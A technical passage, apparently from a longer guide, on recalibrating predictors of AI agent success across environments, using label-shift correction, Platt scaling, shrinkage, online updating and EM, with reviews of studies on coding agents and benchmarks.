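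If runs are longer in one environment, it also matters when the predictor reads the score. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tracked five models on web research and expert-level questions. The confidence that agents stated at the last step had an average AUROC of 0.85, but no signal they tested exceeded 0.60 halfway through. They attribute this partly to agents changing direction. On BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find on the web, 87% of runs contained a detectable change of direction, with an average of 8.5 changes per run. Confidence in an approach that the agent later abandons is weak evidence of whether the final answer is correct. A predictor that reads the score at step 20 might catch most runs near their end in A but halfway through in B, where the same score would be much weaker evidence.

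A new scaffold can have a similar effect. The scaffold is the program that gives a model prompts and tools and carries out its commands. In *EarlyEval*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained predictors on the runs of many agents and tested them on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks. Predictions of success made at a threshold of 0.85 were right 81.8% of the time when the training data contained no runs by the tested agent's model, but only 69.0% of the time when it contained no runs with the agent's scaffold. The tested agents were the same in both comparisons, so their success rates can't explain the difference.

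### A test with labelled runs

The most direct test is to find the correction that the target runs need and compare it with the one that the base rates imply. Suppose a team has labelled $n$ runs in the target environment. Let $s_i$ be the original score of run $i$, let $\bar y$ be the share of the runs that succeeded, and let $\sigma$ be the function that converts log-odds back to a probability. The fitted shift is the number $\delta$ for which

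$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma(\text{logit}\,s_i+\delta)=\bar y.$$

We add the same amount, $\delta$, to every score's log-odds until the average score equals the observed success rate. The average always rises with $\delta$, so there is only one solution, and a few guesses on a spreadsheet will find it. Statistical software gives the same answer if we fit a logistic regression with only a constant and enter the original log-odds as an "offset", a term whose coefficient is fixed at 1. Medical researchers use this method when they move a prognostic model to a new hospital. *Validation and Recalibration of Two Multivariable Prognostic Models for Survival and Independence* calls it recalibration in the large and recommends it where the outcome may have become more or less common.

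The implied shift is $\text{logit}\,\pi_B-\text{logit}\,\pi_A$, the amount that prior correction would add. For the invented examples, the test gives the following results.

| | Harder mix of tasks | Label shift, A to B | Convincing failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score in target, uncorrected | 0.34 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Success rate in target | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Implied shift | −1.82 | −2.77 | −2.77 |
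| Fitted shift | 0 | −2.77 | −3.48 |
| AUROC, source and target | 0.81, 0.75 | 0.825, 0.825 | 0.825, 0.675 |
| Successes with the top score, source and target | 95%, 53% | 60%, 60% | 60%, 60% |
| Failures with the top score, source and target | 33%, 3% | 10%, 10% | 10%, 30% |

A fitted shift near zero means the average score is already right and prior correction would make it wrong. A fitted shift between zero and the implied one suggests that the scores already reflect part of the change, for example because the predictor can see some of the difficulty. The calibrator that Zhang and colleagues trained on HotpotQA and applied to HLE is probably an example. The estimated success rates imply a shift of about −3.3, but its average score was already low enough that a shift of roughly −1 would have been sufficient. If the fitted shift goes beyond the implied one, the runs are scoring higher than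 label shift predicts, as happens when failures become more convincing.

The predictor must also have been calibrated in the source environment. This can be checked by fitting the same shift to labelled source runs, where it should be close to zero. If it isn't, the predictor was already miscalibrated before it was used in the new environment.

A hundred labelled runs can be enough to detect a large discrepancy. In B under label shift, the standard error would be about 0.3 for the fitted shift but only about 0.16 for the difference between the fitted and implied shifts, because a lucky or unlucky sample moves both in the same direction. The discrepancy of 0.71 in the last column is more than four times that smaller standard error. These figures assume independent runs and an accurately measured base rate in A. If several runs share a task, the team should estimate the uncertainty by resampling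 whole tasks, as Cao did.

### What the fitted shift can miss

The two shifts can agree by coincidence. Suppose that in B, successes and failures both score High 20% of the time, Mid 30% and Low 50%. The overall mix of scores is the same as under label shift, so the fitted shift is again −2.77. But the scores no longer distinguish successes from failures, so the AUROC is 0.5. Prior correction would make the average score right, but the scores at High and Low would be wrong. The team therefore has to check both the average score and how scores relate to outcomes.

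A drop in AUROC doesn't always mean that the predictor has become less accurate. In the first example, AUROC falls from 0.81 to 0.75 even though every score stays exactly right. It falls because most tasks in the target are hard, so more pairs of a success and a failure have tied scores. Medical statisticians call this an effect of case mix. *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* suggests comparing the spread of the log-odds in the two populations, because similar cases are harder to rank.

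Sadatsafavi, Saha-Chaudhuri and Petkau (2021), in *Model-Based ROC Curve*, separate the two explanations by computing the ROC curve we should expect if the scores are right. They count a run with a score of 0.6 as 0.6 of a success and 0.4 of a failure. In the first example, this gives an AUROC of 0.75, the same as the observed value, so the drop comes entirely from the mix of tasks. In the second example, the corrected scores imply an AUROC of 0.79, but the observed value is 0.675. They prove that if the average score equals the success rate and the whole expected curve matches the observed one, the scores are calibrated. Both conditions are necessary. In their simulations, the two curves stayed very close when all the odds were wrong by the same factor, which is the error that a changed base rate causes.

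Another useful check is to fit a slope along with the shift. The slope multiplies the original log-odds before the shift is added. Under label shift it is 1, and *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* explains that a slope below 1 usually indicates overconfident predictions. With the convincing failures the slope is about 0.5, so the scores should be only about half as far apart in log-odds. Fitting the shift alone gives −3.48, which would turn the three scores into 0.43, 0.11 and 0.02, while the true frequencies are 0.33, 0.16 and 0.08.

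Finally, the team can test the label-shift assumption by comparing scores among successes in A and B, and separately among failures. Maia Polo and colleagues do this with a permutation test. They pool the runs with the same outcome, shuffle their environment labels, and measure the difference between the two groups again. Repeating this many times shows how large a difference chance alone would produce. With 100 runs in B, the comparison of failures would be fairly sensitive, but there would be only about 20 successes. The share of those successes in High could easily be off by 10 percentage points or more, so failing to find a difference wouldn't be strong evidence that there is none.

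Unlabelled runs are a poor substitute for labelled ones. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) estimates how common each diagnosis has become, adjusts for that, and attributes any remaining difference to the images. A similar check could warn a team that something besides the base rate had changed, but it couldn't show how often High runs succeed in B. Methods that estimate the base rate from unlabelled scores also give badly wrong answers in both counterexamples. *Ensembling Shift Detectors* (2021), which compares methods that work without labels, leaves out changes in how the outcome depends on the inputs because detecting them requires labels.

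### Cao's audit of ten coding agents

In a single-author preprint from September 2026, Cao tested prior correction on SWE-bench Verified using 4,989 public runs. All ten agents attempted the same tasks, so differences in task mix can't explain the results.

The predictor follows the design of Shi and colleagues, who wanted to make benchmarks cheaper by ending runs whose outcome is already clear. After every step, one classifier (the "success head") estimates the probability that the run will succeed, and another (the "failure head") estimates the probability that it will fail. The run stops as soon as either probability reaches 0.95.

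This happened in 2,822 runs. The success head stopped 2,465 of them and was right in 2,333. The failure head stopped 357 and was right in 305. The gap is the average probability at stopping minus the share of predictions that were right, so a positive gap means overconfidence.

The correction shifted the two heads' log-odds by equal amounts in opposite directions. It reduced the pooled gap much more for the failure head than for the success head, and three combinations of agent and head still had gaps of at least 0.10.

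| Agent | Head | Gap before correction | Gap after correction | Runs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | success | 0.186 | 0.142 | 235 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (high) | failure | 0.115 | 0.111 | 61 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | failure | 0.111 | 0.105 | 41 |

The improvement for the failure head is much less impressive than it looks. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded on every task in the collection of runs that Cao used, but the failure head stopped 25 of the model's runs, with an average probability of failure of 0.958, and was wrong every time. A success rate of 100% means infinite odds of success, so the correction pushes every probability of failure to zero. That removes the error completely, but only because Cao already knew that no run had failed.

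Those 25 runs account for 0.067 of the original pooled gap of 0.106. Without them, the gap for the other nine agents is about 0.042 before any correction, the same as the pooled gap after correction. Nearly all of the reported improvement therefore seems to come from one agent with a perfect record. Cao recognised this case as abnormal and excluded it when counting the large remaining gaps, but the original pooled figure still includes it. A perfect record on some 500 software tasks is also suspicious. If the collection recorded some of Gemini's failures as successes, the failure head may have been right about some of those 25 runs.

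There is some evidence that base rates matter. The success head made more errors on agents with lower success rates (rank correlation −0.79, or −0.71 without Gemini), as label shift would predict. But the differences in success rates were too small to explain the largest errors. GPT-5 mini's average score at stopping was about 0.97, but only 78% of the stopped runs succeeded. If all of those runs are treated as having the average score, the correction was a shift of about −0.9, while matching the success rate would have taken about −2.2. This fits the second counterexample, in which failures are more convincing than the base rate can explain.

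Changing the threshold also suggests that the remaining problem is not a single missing shift in log-odds. When Cao raised the threshold from 0.90 to 0.975, GPT-5 mini's corrected gap grew from 0.113 to 0.170. With a single missing shift, the gap should have shrunk, because a fixed shift in log-odds changes a probability less the closer that probability is to 1.

Cao also checked whether the errors came from retraining the predictor for each target. For each of the 45 pairs of agents, Cao trained one predictor on the other eight agents and applied it to both. The median difference between the two agents' corrected gaps was small, at 0.018 for the success head and 0.039 for the failure head, and didn't meet the criterion Cao had set in advance for a general problem across agents. But GPT-5 mini's success gap appeared in all nine of its pairs (median 0.138), and Claude Opus 4.6's failure gap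 appeared in all eight of its pairs with enough data (median 0.111). Both gaps also persisted when Cao split the tasks into halves. These checks make it unlikely that a particular training set caused the errors, although the pairs reuse the same target runs and so aren't independent confirmations.

Results on the second benchmark, TerminalBench, were mostly inconclusive. Cao used 15,889 runs by 29 models with the same scaffold, and about a third of the runs succeeded. At the 0.95 threshold, the success head made enough predictions to assess for only one model, and it made none for GPT-5 mini. Shi and colleagues had also found that their success head rarely reached this threshold on TerminalBench. For Claude Opus 4.6, the failure head stopped 45 runs on 14 tasks and had a corrected gap of 0.062, with a 95% interval from −0.109 to 0.256. This interval is compatible both with no error and with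 a larger error than on SWE-bench.

The failure head's corrected scores were usually accurate, with a median absolute gap of only 0.010 across the 27 models with enough predictions. The exception was Gemini 3 Pro Preview, where the correction made the scores less accurate. All 23 predictions that it would fail were right, and their original scores must have been at least 0.95, but the correction lowered their average to 0.894.

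All of these results concern scores at the moment of stopping, so they are limited evidence about a predictor in ordinary use. The gaps exclude the 2,167 SWE-bench runs that never reached the threshold, so a team can't use the audit to check whether a score of 0.3 or 0.7 is accurate after correction.

Stopping at the first high score can also create overconfidence, even when the environment stays the same. Shi and colleagues calibrated their classifiers on scores from all the steps of a run, but the stopping rule uses only the first score above the threshold. In a run of 50 steps, the score has many chances to cross the threshold by mistake. Scores that are right on average over all steps may therefore be too high at the steps where runs stop. The small pooled gap for the success head suggests the effect is modest there. Measuring the gap on new runs by the source agents would show how much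 of the error was present before the transfer.

Cao also applied the correction after the runs had stopped, so it didn't change any stopping decisions. A team that used corrected scores from the start would stop different runs at different steps. GPT-5 mini's corrected average was about 0.93, below the threshold of 0.95, so many of the runs that Cao counted would have continued. Their scores might have risen again, or fallen as the agent ran into trouble, and the audit can't measure how accurate the predictor would have been at those later stopping points.

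## Correcting the scores with a measured success rate

The most reliable way to learn the target environment's base rate is to check how some of its runs ended. A few dozen runs are enough to start with, if the team picks them at random. The procedure has six steps.

1. Draw a random sample of runs from the target environment, without regard to their scores.
2. Verify the outcome of every run in the sample.
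3. Estimate the success rate, with a 95% interval.
4. Shift every score's log-odds by the difference between the target and source rates.
5. Reset the thresholds for accepting, reviewing and stopping runs.
6. Check the corrected scores on fresh runs.

### How many runs to verify

Suppose a team verifies 50 runs in B and finds 10 successes. Its estimate of 0.20 happens to be exactly right, but the team can't know that. Let $\hat p$ be the observed success rate and $n$ the number of runs. The Wilson interval, which behaves better in small samples than the textbook "plus or minus two standard errors", is

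$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

In this example, the base rate could be anywhere from 0.11 to 0.33. A High score multiplies the base-rate odds by 6, so at the lower end the odds of success are 0.127 × 6 = 0.76, a probability of 0.43. At the upper end they are 0.493 × 6 = 2.96, a probability of 0.75. After 50 checks, the team still can't tell whether a High run is more likely to succeed than fail.

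| Verified runs | Successes | Interval for base rate | High | Mid | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 0.11–0.33 | 0.43–0.75 | 0.11–0.33 | 0.02–0.08 |
| 200 | 40 | 0.15–0.26 | 0.52–0.68 | 0.15–0.26 | 0.03–0.06 |

Quadrupling the number of runs halves the width of the interval. The team would need to verify about 550 runs to estimate the High score to within 0.05.

The interval matters most when successes are very rare. If none of 20 runs succeeded, an estimated rate of zero would make every corrected score zero. But the Wilson interval extends up to 0.16, and at that base rate a High run still has a 0.54 probability of success.

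All these figures assume independent runs. If the 50 runs are five attempts at each of ten tasks, and attempts at the same task always end the same way, the team has only ten independent observations. Two successes in ten give an interval from 0.06 to 0.51.

Grading more runs doesn't correct for wrong labels. A judge that mislabels 10% of successes and 10% of failures would report a success rate of 0.26 in B instead of 0.20, however many runs it graded, and the corrected High score would be 0.68 instead of 0.60. The reported rate is too high because B has more failures than successes, so more failures are mislabeled as successes than the reverse.

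The source rate also has to be the success rate in the data used to calibrate the predictor. Developers often balance their training data so that half the runs are successes. A predictor fitted to such data and never recalibrated would give High runs a score of 0.86, and the correct source rate would be 0.50. If the team instead used A's actual rate of 0.80, it would wrongly correct High to 0.27 in B.

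### Resetting thresholds and checking the result

Some thresholds come from costs. Suppose a review costs \$5 and always catches a failure, while a failed run that nobody reviews costs \$50. Accepting a run with success probability $p$ costs $50(1-p)$ on average, so it is cheaper than a review when $p$ is above 0.9. This calculation doesn't depend on the base rate, so the team should keep 0.9 and apply it to the corrected scores. If its software can only use the original scores, the equivalent threshold in B is 0.993, because converting back to the original scale multiplies the odds of 9 by 16.

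The number of runs the team needs to verify also depends on the threshold. With 50 runs, the High score could be as high as 0.75, which is well below the threshold of 0.9, so 50 runs are enough to show that the team should review everything. If an unreviewed failure cost only \$10, the threshold would be 0.5, which is inside the range from 0.43 to 0.75. The team would then need about 200 runs to show that accepting High runs is worthwhile, and the margin would be narrow.

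Teams set other thresholds according to workload. A team that can review half its runs might review every run scored below High in A, where half the runs are scored High. In B only a fifth are, so the same cutoff would send 80% of runs to reviewers. The team has to choose a new cutoff from the distribution of scores in B.

The last step needs fresh runs because a correction always looks good on the runs that produced it. Verifying 50 fresh High runs is more informative than verifying a random sample of 50, which would contain only about ten High runs. Six successes in ten would give an interval of 0.31 to 0.83 for the success rate, while 30 in 50 would give 0.46 to 0.72, which would rule out the 0.33 of the example with convincing failures. Picking runs by score is fine for this check because it compares outcomes only among runs with the same score.

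### Choosing between a shift and a slope

The base-rate shift is the simplest correction, and the team doesn't even need to have scored the runs it verified. If it has both scores and outcomes for the same runs, it can use the fitted shift, the same number that tests for label shift, as the correction itself. Or it can fit a slope as well:

$$\text{logit}\,p = a + b\,\text{logit}\,s.$$

This is Platt scaling, which John Platt devised for an older type of classifier. Setting the slope $b$ to 1 gives the fitted shift, and setting it to 0 gives every run the same probability. Like the two shifts, Platt scaling keeps the scores in order as long as the slope is positive.

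The table compares the three methods on the invented examples. The ranges for 50 and 200 runs are large-sample approximations, and the one for Platt scaling with 50 runs is especially rough. The last three rows show the results each method would give with unlimited data.

| | Shift by base rates | Fitted shift | Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data from the target | outcomes | scores and outcomes | scores and outcomes |
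| High in B, 50 runs | 0.43–0.75 | 0.40–0.77 | 0.32–0.83 |
| High in B, 200 runs | 0.52–0.68 | 0.50–0.69 | 0.45–0.73 |
| Harder mix of tasks: easy task, truly 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Convincing failures: High, truly 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Scores unrelated to outcomes: High, truly 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

Assuming label shift makes the estimate more precise, but much less accurate if the assumption is wrong. The fitted shift is only slightly less precise and also handles the harder mix of tasks, so it is usually the better choice when the scores are available. Platt scaling corrects the most, but 50 runs are too few to estimate its slope precisely. If the true slope were 1, the fitted slope could easily be 0.4 or 1.6. With 200 runs, the range narrows to about 0.7 to 1.3, which is narrow enough to detect a true slope of 0.5.

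An agent's stated confidence needs at least a fitted shift, because nobody has calibrated it in a source environment, so there is no source rate to shift from. Agents also often report 100% confidence. A probability of 1 has infinite log-odds, so no finite shift can lower it, and the team has to cap such scores first, for example at 0.99.

### Recalibrating scores that barely rank the runs

Platt scaling can make nearly useless scores look excellent. Kaddour and colleagues drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software tasks whose solutions change an average of 107 lines across 4.1 files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all since replaced by newer models, attempted them. For each attempt, a second agent built on the same model read the task, the proposed patch and the patched code, then estimated the probability that the patch was correct. It could look through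 the files but not run the tests.

| Model | Success rate | Mean estimate | AUROC | ECE | Brier score | Brier score of always predicting the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.20 |

The last column is calculated from the success rates. All three models overestimated their chances of success by 34 to 55 percentage points, and their predictions barely ranked successes above failures. The 95% intervals for AUROC were 0.46 to 0.70 for GPT and 0.42 to 0.67 for Claude, so both include chance (0.5).

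Estimates made before the run, from only the task and the original code, ranked runs slightly better for every model (0.62, 0.53 and 0.64), but none of the differences was significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that seeing a plausible patch makes the agent more confident and draws its attention away from how hard the task is. Gemini's estimates before the run averaged 99%, so they could differ little between tasks.

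The estimates mostly fell during the run. Claude's average dropped from 0.58 a quarter of the way through to 0.17 at three quarters, which is below its success rate. The drop was of little use for predicting the outcome, since Claude's confidence fell slightly more in runs that succeeded (by 0.46) than in those that failed (by 0.38).

Kaddour and colleagues also told the reviewing agent to look for bugs before giving its estimate, which reduced the ECE for all three models. The prompt might have helped the agent recognise bad patches, in which case the estimates should have fallen mainly for failed runs. Or it might have lowered the estimates for good and bad patches alike, which would have reduced the ECE just because the original estimates were far too high. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers measured how far the estimates fell among successful runs and among failed ones.

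| Model | Fall, successful runs | Fall, failed runs | p-value for the difference | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.58 → 0.55 | 0.42 → 0.30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.51 → 0.57 | 0.66 → 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.55 → 0.64 | 0.37 → 0.24 |

For GPT, the bug-finding prompt lowered scores almost uniformly, so a fitted shift could do the same thing more cheaply. (Bug-finding cost \$0.52 per task, against \$0.23 for an ordinary review.) For Gemini and Claude, scores fell further for failed runs than for successful ones, which suggests that the prompt gave the agent some information. But with as few as 22 successes per model, neither difference was significant, so a larger experiment is needed to test whether the prompt produced a better signal for these two.

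To support the conclusion about GPT, Kaddour and colleagues applied Platt scaling to its ordinary estimates and got an ECE of 0.01, far below the 0.30 from the bug-finding prompt. The comparison is fair, but a low ECE doesn't mean the scaled estimates were useful. When scores barely separate successful runs from failed ones, the best slope is close to zero, so Platt scaling moves almost every estimate to about 0.35, much like the constant predictor. The ECE was probably also lower because the scaling was fitted and tested on the same 100 runs. On 100 new runs, even predicting the true success rate every time would typically give an ECE of about 0.04.

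Always predicting the success rate would have given a better Brier score than every method in the researchers' summary, including the bug-finding prompt, for every model. A team that has labelled runs and plans to recalibrate should therefore compare methods by how well they rank runs. For GPT, taking the higher of the estimates before and after the run gave the best AUROC (0.68). That method's ECE of 0.44 was the worst or tied for worst, but recalibration could fix it. The AUROC might be due to luck, since there were only 100 tasks.

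### Borrowing from similar environments

A team that has only a handful of labelled runs in a new environment may have plenty from similar ones. It can combine the two by treating the similar environments as $m$ extra runs with their average success rate $r$. If $k$ of the $n$ new runs succeeded, the combined estimate is

$$\frac{k + mr}{n + m}.$$

Statisticians call this shrinkage. Suppose similar environments have an average success rate of 0.35 and the team sets $m=20$. One success in 5 runs then gives an estimate of (1 + 7)/25 = 0.32 instead of 0.20, ten in 50 give 0.24, and 40 in 200 give 0.21. The average from similar environments affects the estimate a lot at first and less as labels accumulate.

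The right $m$ depends on how much the similar environments differ. If their true success rates follow a beta distribution, the usual model for rates that vary between groups, then $m = r(1-r)/v - 1$, where $v$ is the variance of those rates. With a mean of 0.35, a standard deviation of 0.10 between environments gives an $m$ of about 22, and a standard deviation of 0.20 gives about 5. The observed rates vary more than the true ones because each comes from a finite sample, so a team that doesn't subtract this sampling variance will shrink too little.

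Shrinkage does harm if the environments aren't alike. If the team treated A as similar to B and gave it the weight of 20 runs, ten successes in 50 would become an estimate of 0.37, and the High score would be 0.78 instead of 0.60. The neighbours should share the things that affect success, such as the type of task, the tools and the agent.

### Measuring the rate on the wrong runs

Teams naturally check the runs they use. Suppose the team in B still accepts runs with an original score of at least 0.9 and verifies only those. It finds that 60% succeeded and takes this as the base rate for all runs in B. Prior correction then gives 0.90, 0.60 and 0.20 for High, Mid and Low, when the true success rates are 0.60, 0.20 and 0.04. The High score still meets the threshold of 0.9, so the team keeps accepting these runs, 40% of which fail.

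The mistake is counting the same evidence twice. Those runs were in the sample because they scored High, so their success rate of 60% already includes the evidence from their scores. Fitting the shift avoids this because it compares each run's outcome with that run's own score. Fitting to the High runs alone would give the correct shift of −2.77, but applying it to Mid and Low assumes that they need the same shift. In the example with convincing failures, this method would correctly give High 0.33, but it would give Mid 0.08 instead of 0.16 and Low 0.01 instead of 0.08.

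A random sample solves the problem, and the team can still use results from the accepted runs. In a batch of 1,000, it could verify all 200 High runs and a random tenth of the other 800, counting each sampled run ten times. It would expect 120 successes among the High runs and 8 among the 80 sampled runs, which count as 80, for an estimated rate of (120 + 80)/1,000 = 0.20.

Another mismatch arises when the team measures the success rate over all runs but reads the scores partway through. Suppose the team reads the scores at step 20, and 120 of B's 200 successful runs and 80 of its 800 failed runs finish before then. The runs that reach the checkpoint include 80 that will succeed and 720 that will fail, a base rate of 0.10. If a High score still has a likelihood ratio of 6, the correct probability is 0.40, but using the overall rate of 0.20 would give 0.60. If many failing agents give up early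 instead, the overall rate can give too low a probability. In both environments, the team should measure the success rate among runs that reach the checkpoint.

It also needs a checkpoint that is identifiable while the run is still going. Kaddour and colleagues asked for estimates after 25, 50 and 75% of each run's steps, which works for finished runs. In a live run, the total number of steps is still unknown, so a fixed number of steps or amount of spending is more practical.

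### When an upgrade makes the rate out of date

A measured success rate applies only to the version of the agent it was measured on. Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of turn-based games whose rules and goals the agent has to work out for itself, show how quickly a rate can become outdated. When ARC Prize released the benchmark in March 2026, the best score was 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. By July 24 it was 30.16%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a new record of 62.7%.

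Those results all come from ARC Prize's standard harness, the minimal scaffold it uses to compare models from different companies. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, GPT-5.6 Sol's earlier 7.8% did too. The comparison with March is still not exact. In *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize announced a new default prompt and said it would not retest the six models already tested because of the cost.

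The scores also differ from success rates because they compare the number of actions the agent takes with a human baseline and square the ratio. An agent that finishes a level in twice as many actions as the baseline earns a quarter of the credit. If the scores were success rates, switching from July's best model to September's would multiply the odds of success by 3.9. Assuming label shift, a corrected score of 0.60 should then become 0.85. A team that kept using the old rate would keep paying people to review work that it could accept.

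A change of settings can alter an agent's success rate, just as a new model can. On the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort and 62.7% at the maximum. Its best score was 99.9% with a harness that kept the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar jump for GPT-5.6 Sol. A team should therefore record the model, scaffold and settings beside each measured rate, and measure again when any of them changes.

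An upgrade may also change what failures look like, so the team should collect scores along with the new outcomes and refit the shift. Companies sometimes update models without much notice, so it also makes sense to keep verifying a few random runs. If the success rate in B rose from 0.20 to 0.50, an alarm that goes off at 8 or more successes in 20 verified runs would catch the change 87% of the time. If the rate stayed at 0.20, the alarm would go off about 3% of the time.

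### Updating the correction as outcomes arrive

A team can adjust the correction with every new outcome instead of measuring the success rate again after each change. Armstrong (2026) tested this in *MARGIN* for a program that puts the same question to several language models and chooses among their answers. The models gave single answers with a stated confidence and didn't carry out multi-step runs, so the results apply to agents only by analogy.

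MARGIN splits stated confidence into three equal bands. For each model and band, it keeps running averages of accuracy and stated confidence. Each new outcome gets a weight of 0.04 and the weight of older ones shrinks by 4%, so an outcome's influence fades over roughly 25 answers. To correct a new score, MARGIN multiplies it by average accuracy divided by average confidence. If a model is right 60% of the time in a band where its stated confidence averages 90%, a score of 0.90 becomes 0.60. For bands with few outcomes, MARGIN relies partly on the model's overall ratio, using a weighting like the shrinkage formula with $m=100$.

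Multiplying probabilities can distort scores within a band, as it does when a team rescales all the scores in an environment. In the invented example, High (0.96) and Mid (0.80) both fall in MARGIN's top band. In B, the answers in that band would be right 36% of the time with an average confidence of 0.864, a ratio of 0.417. MARGIN's scores would therefore settle at 0.40 for High and 0.33 for Mid, but the true success rates are 0.60 and 0.20.

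Armstrong let the methods learn on an easier set of questions, then switched to a harder set without resetting the methods. The coding tests moved from HumanEval or MBPP, two sets of short programming problems, to the hard part of BigCodeBench. Another test moved from science and technology questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, to business questions in the harder MMLU-Pro. The table gives the ECE after the switch for nine models together. Online Platt scaling slightly adjusts a shift and a slope after each outcome, and the windowed method multiplies confidence by a single ratio computed from the model's last 200 answers.

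| Method | HumanEval to BigCodeBench | MBPP to BigCodeBench | MMLU to MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, uncorrected | 0.668 | 0.668 | 0.187 |
| Windowed ratio | 0.414 | 0.385 | 0.074 |
| Online Platt scaling | 0.153 | 0.134 | 0.032 |
| MARGIN | 0.130 | 0.119 | 0.029 |
| MARGIN, learning only from the top-scoring model | 0.465 | 0.418 | 0.091 |

Armstrong compared MARGIN with five alternatives. On the coding switches, MARGIN had a lower ECE than all five. On MMLU-Pro, it had a lower ECE than four of them, and its lead over the fifth, online Platt scaling, could be chance. On a switch to harder mathematics problems, most of the comparisons were inconclusive.

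MARGIN probably beat the windowed methods mostly because it discounts old outcomes faster. BigCodeBench had at most 144 outcomes per model, so a window of 200 answers always included some from the easier HumanEval. When Armstrong slowed MARGIN's updates to give it a memory of about 200 outcomes, its ECE after the switch from HumanEval rose to 0.471. The bands mattered much less, since a single band did as well as three. When the methods started on BigCodeBench with no earlier outcomes, four of the five alternatives beat MARGIN. MARGIN initially relies on stated confidence and needs dozens of outcomes to correct for it.

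A running average with a short memory gives a noisier estimate. With a weight of 0.04 on each new outcome, it is about as precise as a plain average of 49 outcomes, however long it has been running. At a base rate of 0.20, that is about the precision of the 50-run sample, which gave a range of 0.43 to 0.75 for a High score. A team whose agent rarely changes would do better with a smaller weight, so that the average draws on more outcomes.

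MARGIN also improved the choice of answers. In separate tests with 18 models and no earlier history, weighting votes by corrected confidence raised the share of correct answers from 87.9% to 92.3% on MBPP and from 13.9% to 27.9% on BigCodeBench. The gain on HumanEval was inconclusive. On BigCodeBench, the models with the highest stated confidence tended to be the least accurate, so much of the benefit may come from learning which models to trust, which can't help a team with a single agent.

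In the main experiments, MARGIN received feedback on whether each usable answer from every model was right. This feedback is easy to get for short programs with automatic tests, but much harder for agent runs that a person has to judge. When only the model with the highest corrected confidence received feedback on each question, ECE was more than three times as high after the coding switches. Armstrong attributes this increase to seldom-chosen models, whose estimates were therefore rarely updated.

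It isn't clear how much of the damage comes from choosing which answers to check and how much from checking fewer. With nine models sharing 144 questions, each would get about 16 outcomes on average. If those outcomes were evenly spread, the old history would still carry about 75% of the weight on average over the harder questions, compared with 19% with full feedback. That difference alone could produce most of the rise in ECE. Armstrong could have separated the two effects by checking one randomly chosen model for each question. A team with limited reviewers would also want to know how well this scheme works, since it needs only one check per question.

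## Estimating the success rate without outcome labels

A team often has thousands of scored runs in a new environment before anyone has checked whether any of them succeeded. The scores alone contain some information about the success rate. Half of the runs in A score High, but only a fifth do in B. Under label shift, this can only happen if a smaller share of runs succeeds in B.

Averaging the scores overestimates B's success rate because each score still reflects A's base rate of 0.80. The average in B is 0.63, but only 20% of runs succeed. Statisticians mainly use two methods to estimate the new rate, expectation-maximization (EM) and the confusion-matrix method. Both assume label shift.

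### Expectation-maximization

The average of 0.63 is too high, but it is closer to the truth than 0.80. EM uses it as a new guess at the base rate, corrects the scores with that guess, averages them again, and repeats. If $s_i$ is the original score of run $i$, $m$ is the number of unlabelled runs and $\pi_t$ is the current guess, each round computes

$$p_i = \frac{\frac{\pi_t}{\pi_A}\,s_i}{\frac{\pi_t}{\pi_A}\,s_i+\frac{1-\pi_t}{1-\pi_A}\,(1-s_i)}, \qquad \pi_{t+1}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}p_i .$$

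The first formula is prior correction, and the second takes the average. In B, 20% of runs score High, 30% Mid and 50% Low, which gives the following results.

| Round | Assumed rate | High | Mid | Low | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.32 |
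| 5 | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| Limit | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

The estimate reaches 0.205 after 13 rounds and settles at 0.20, the true rate. The corrected scores come out of the same calculation.

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, made this method popular. They showed that it looks for the success rate that makes the observed scores most likely. Leaving out a constant, the log-likelihood is

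$$\ell(\pi)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\left[\pi\,\frac{s_i}{\pi_A}+(1-\pi)\,\frac{1-s_i}{1-\pi_A}\right].$$

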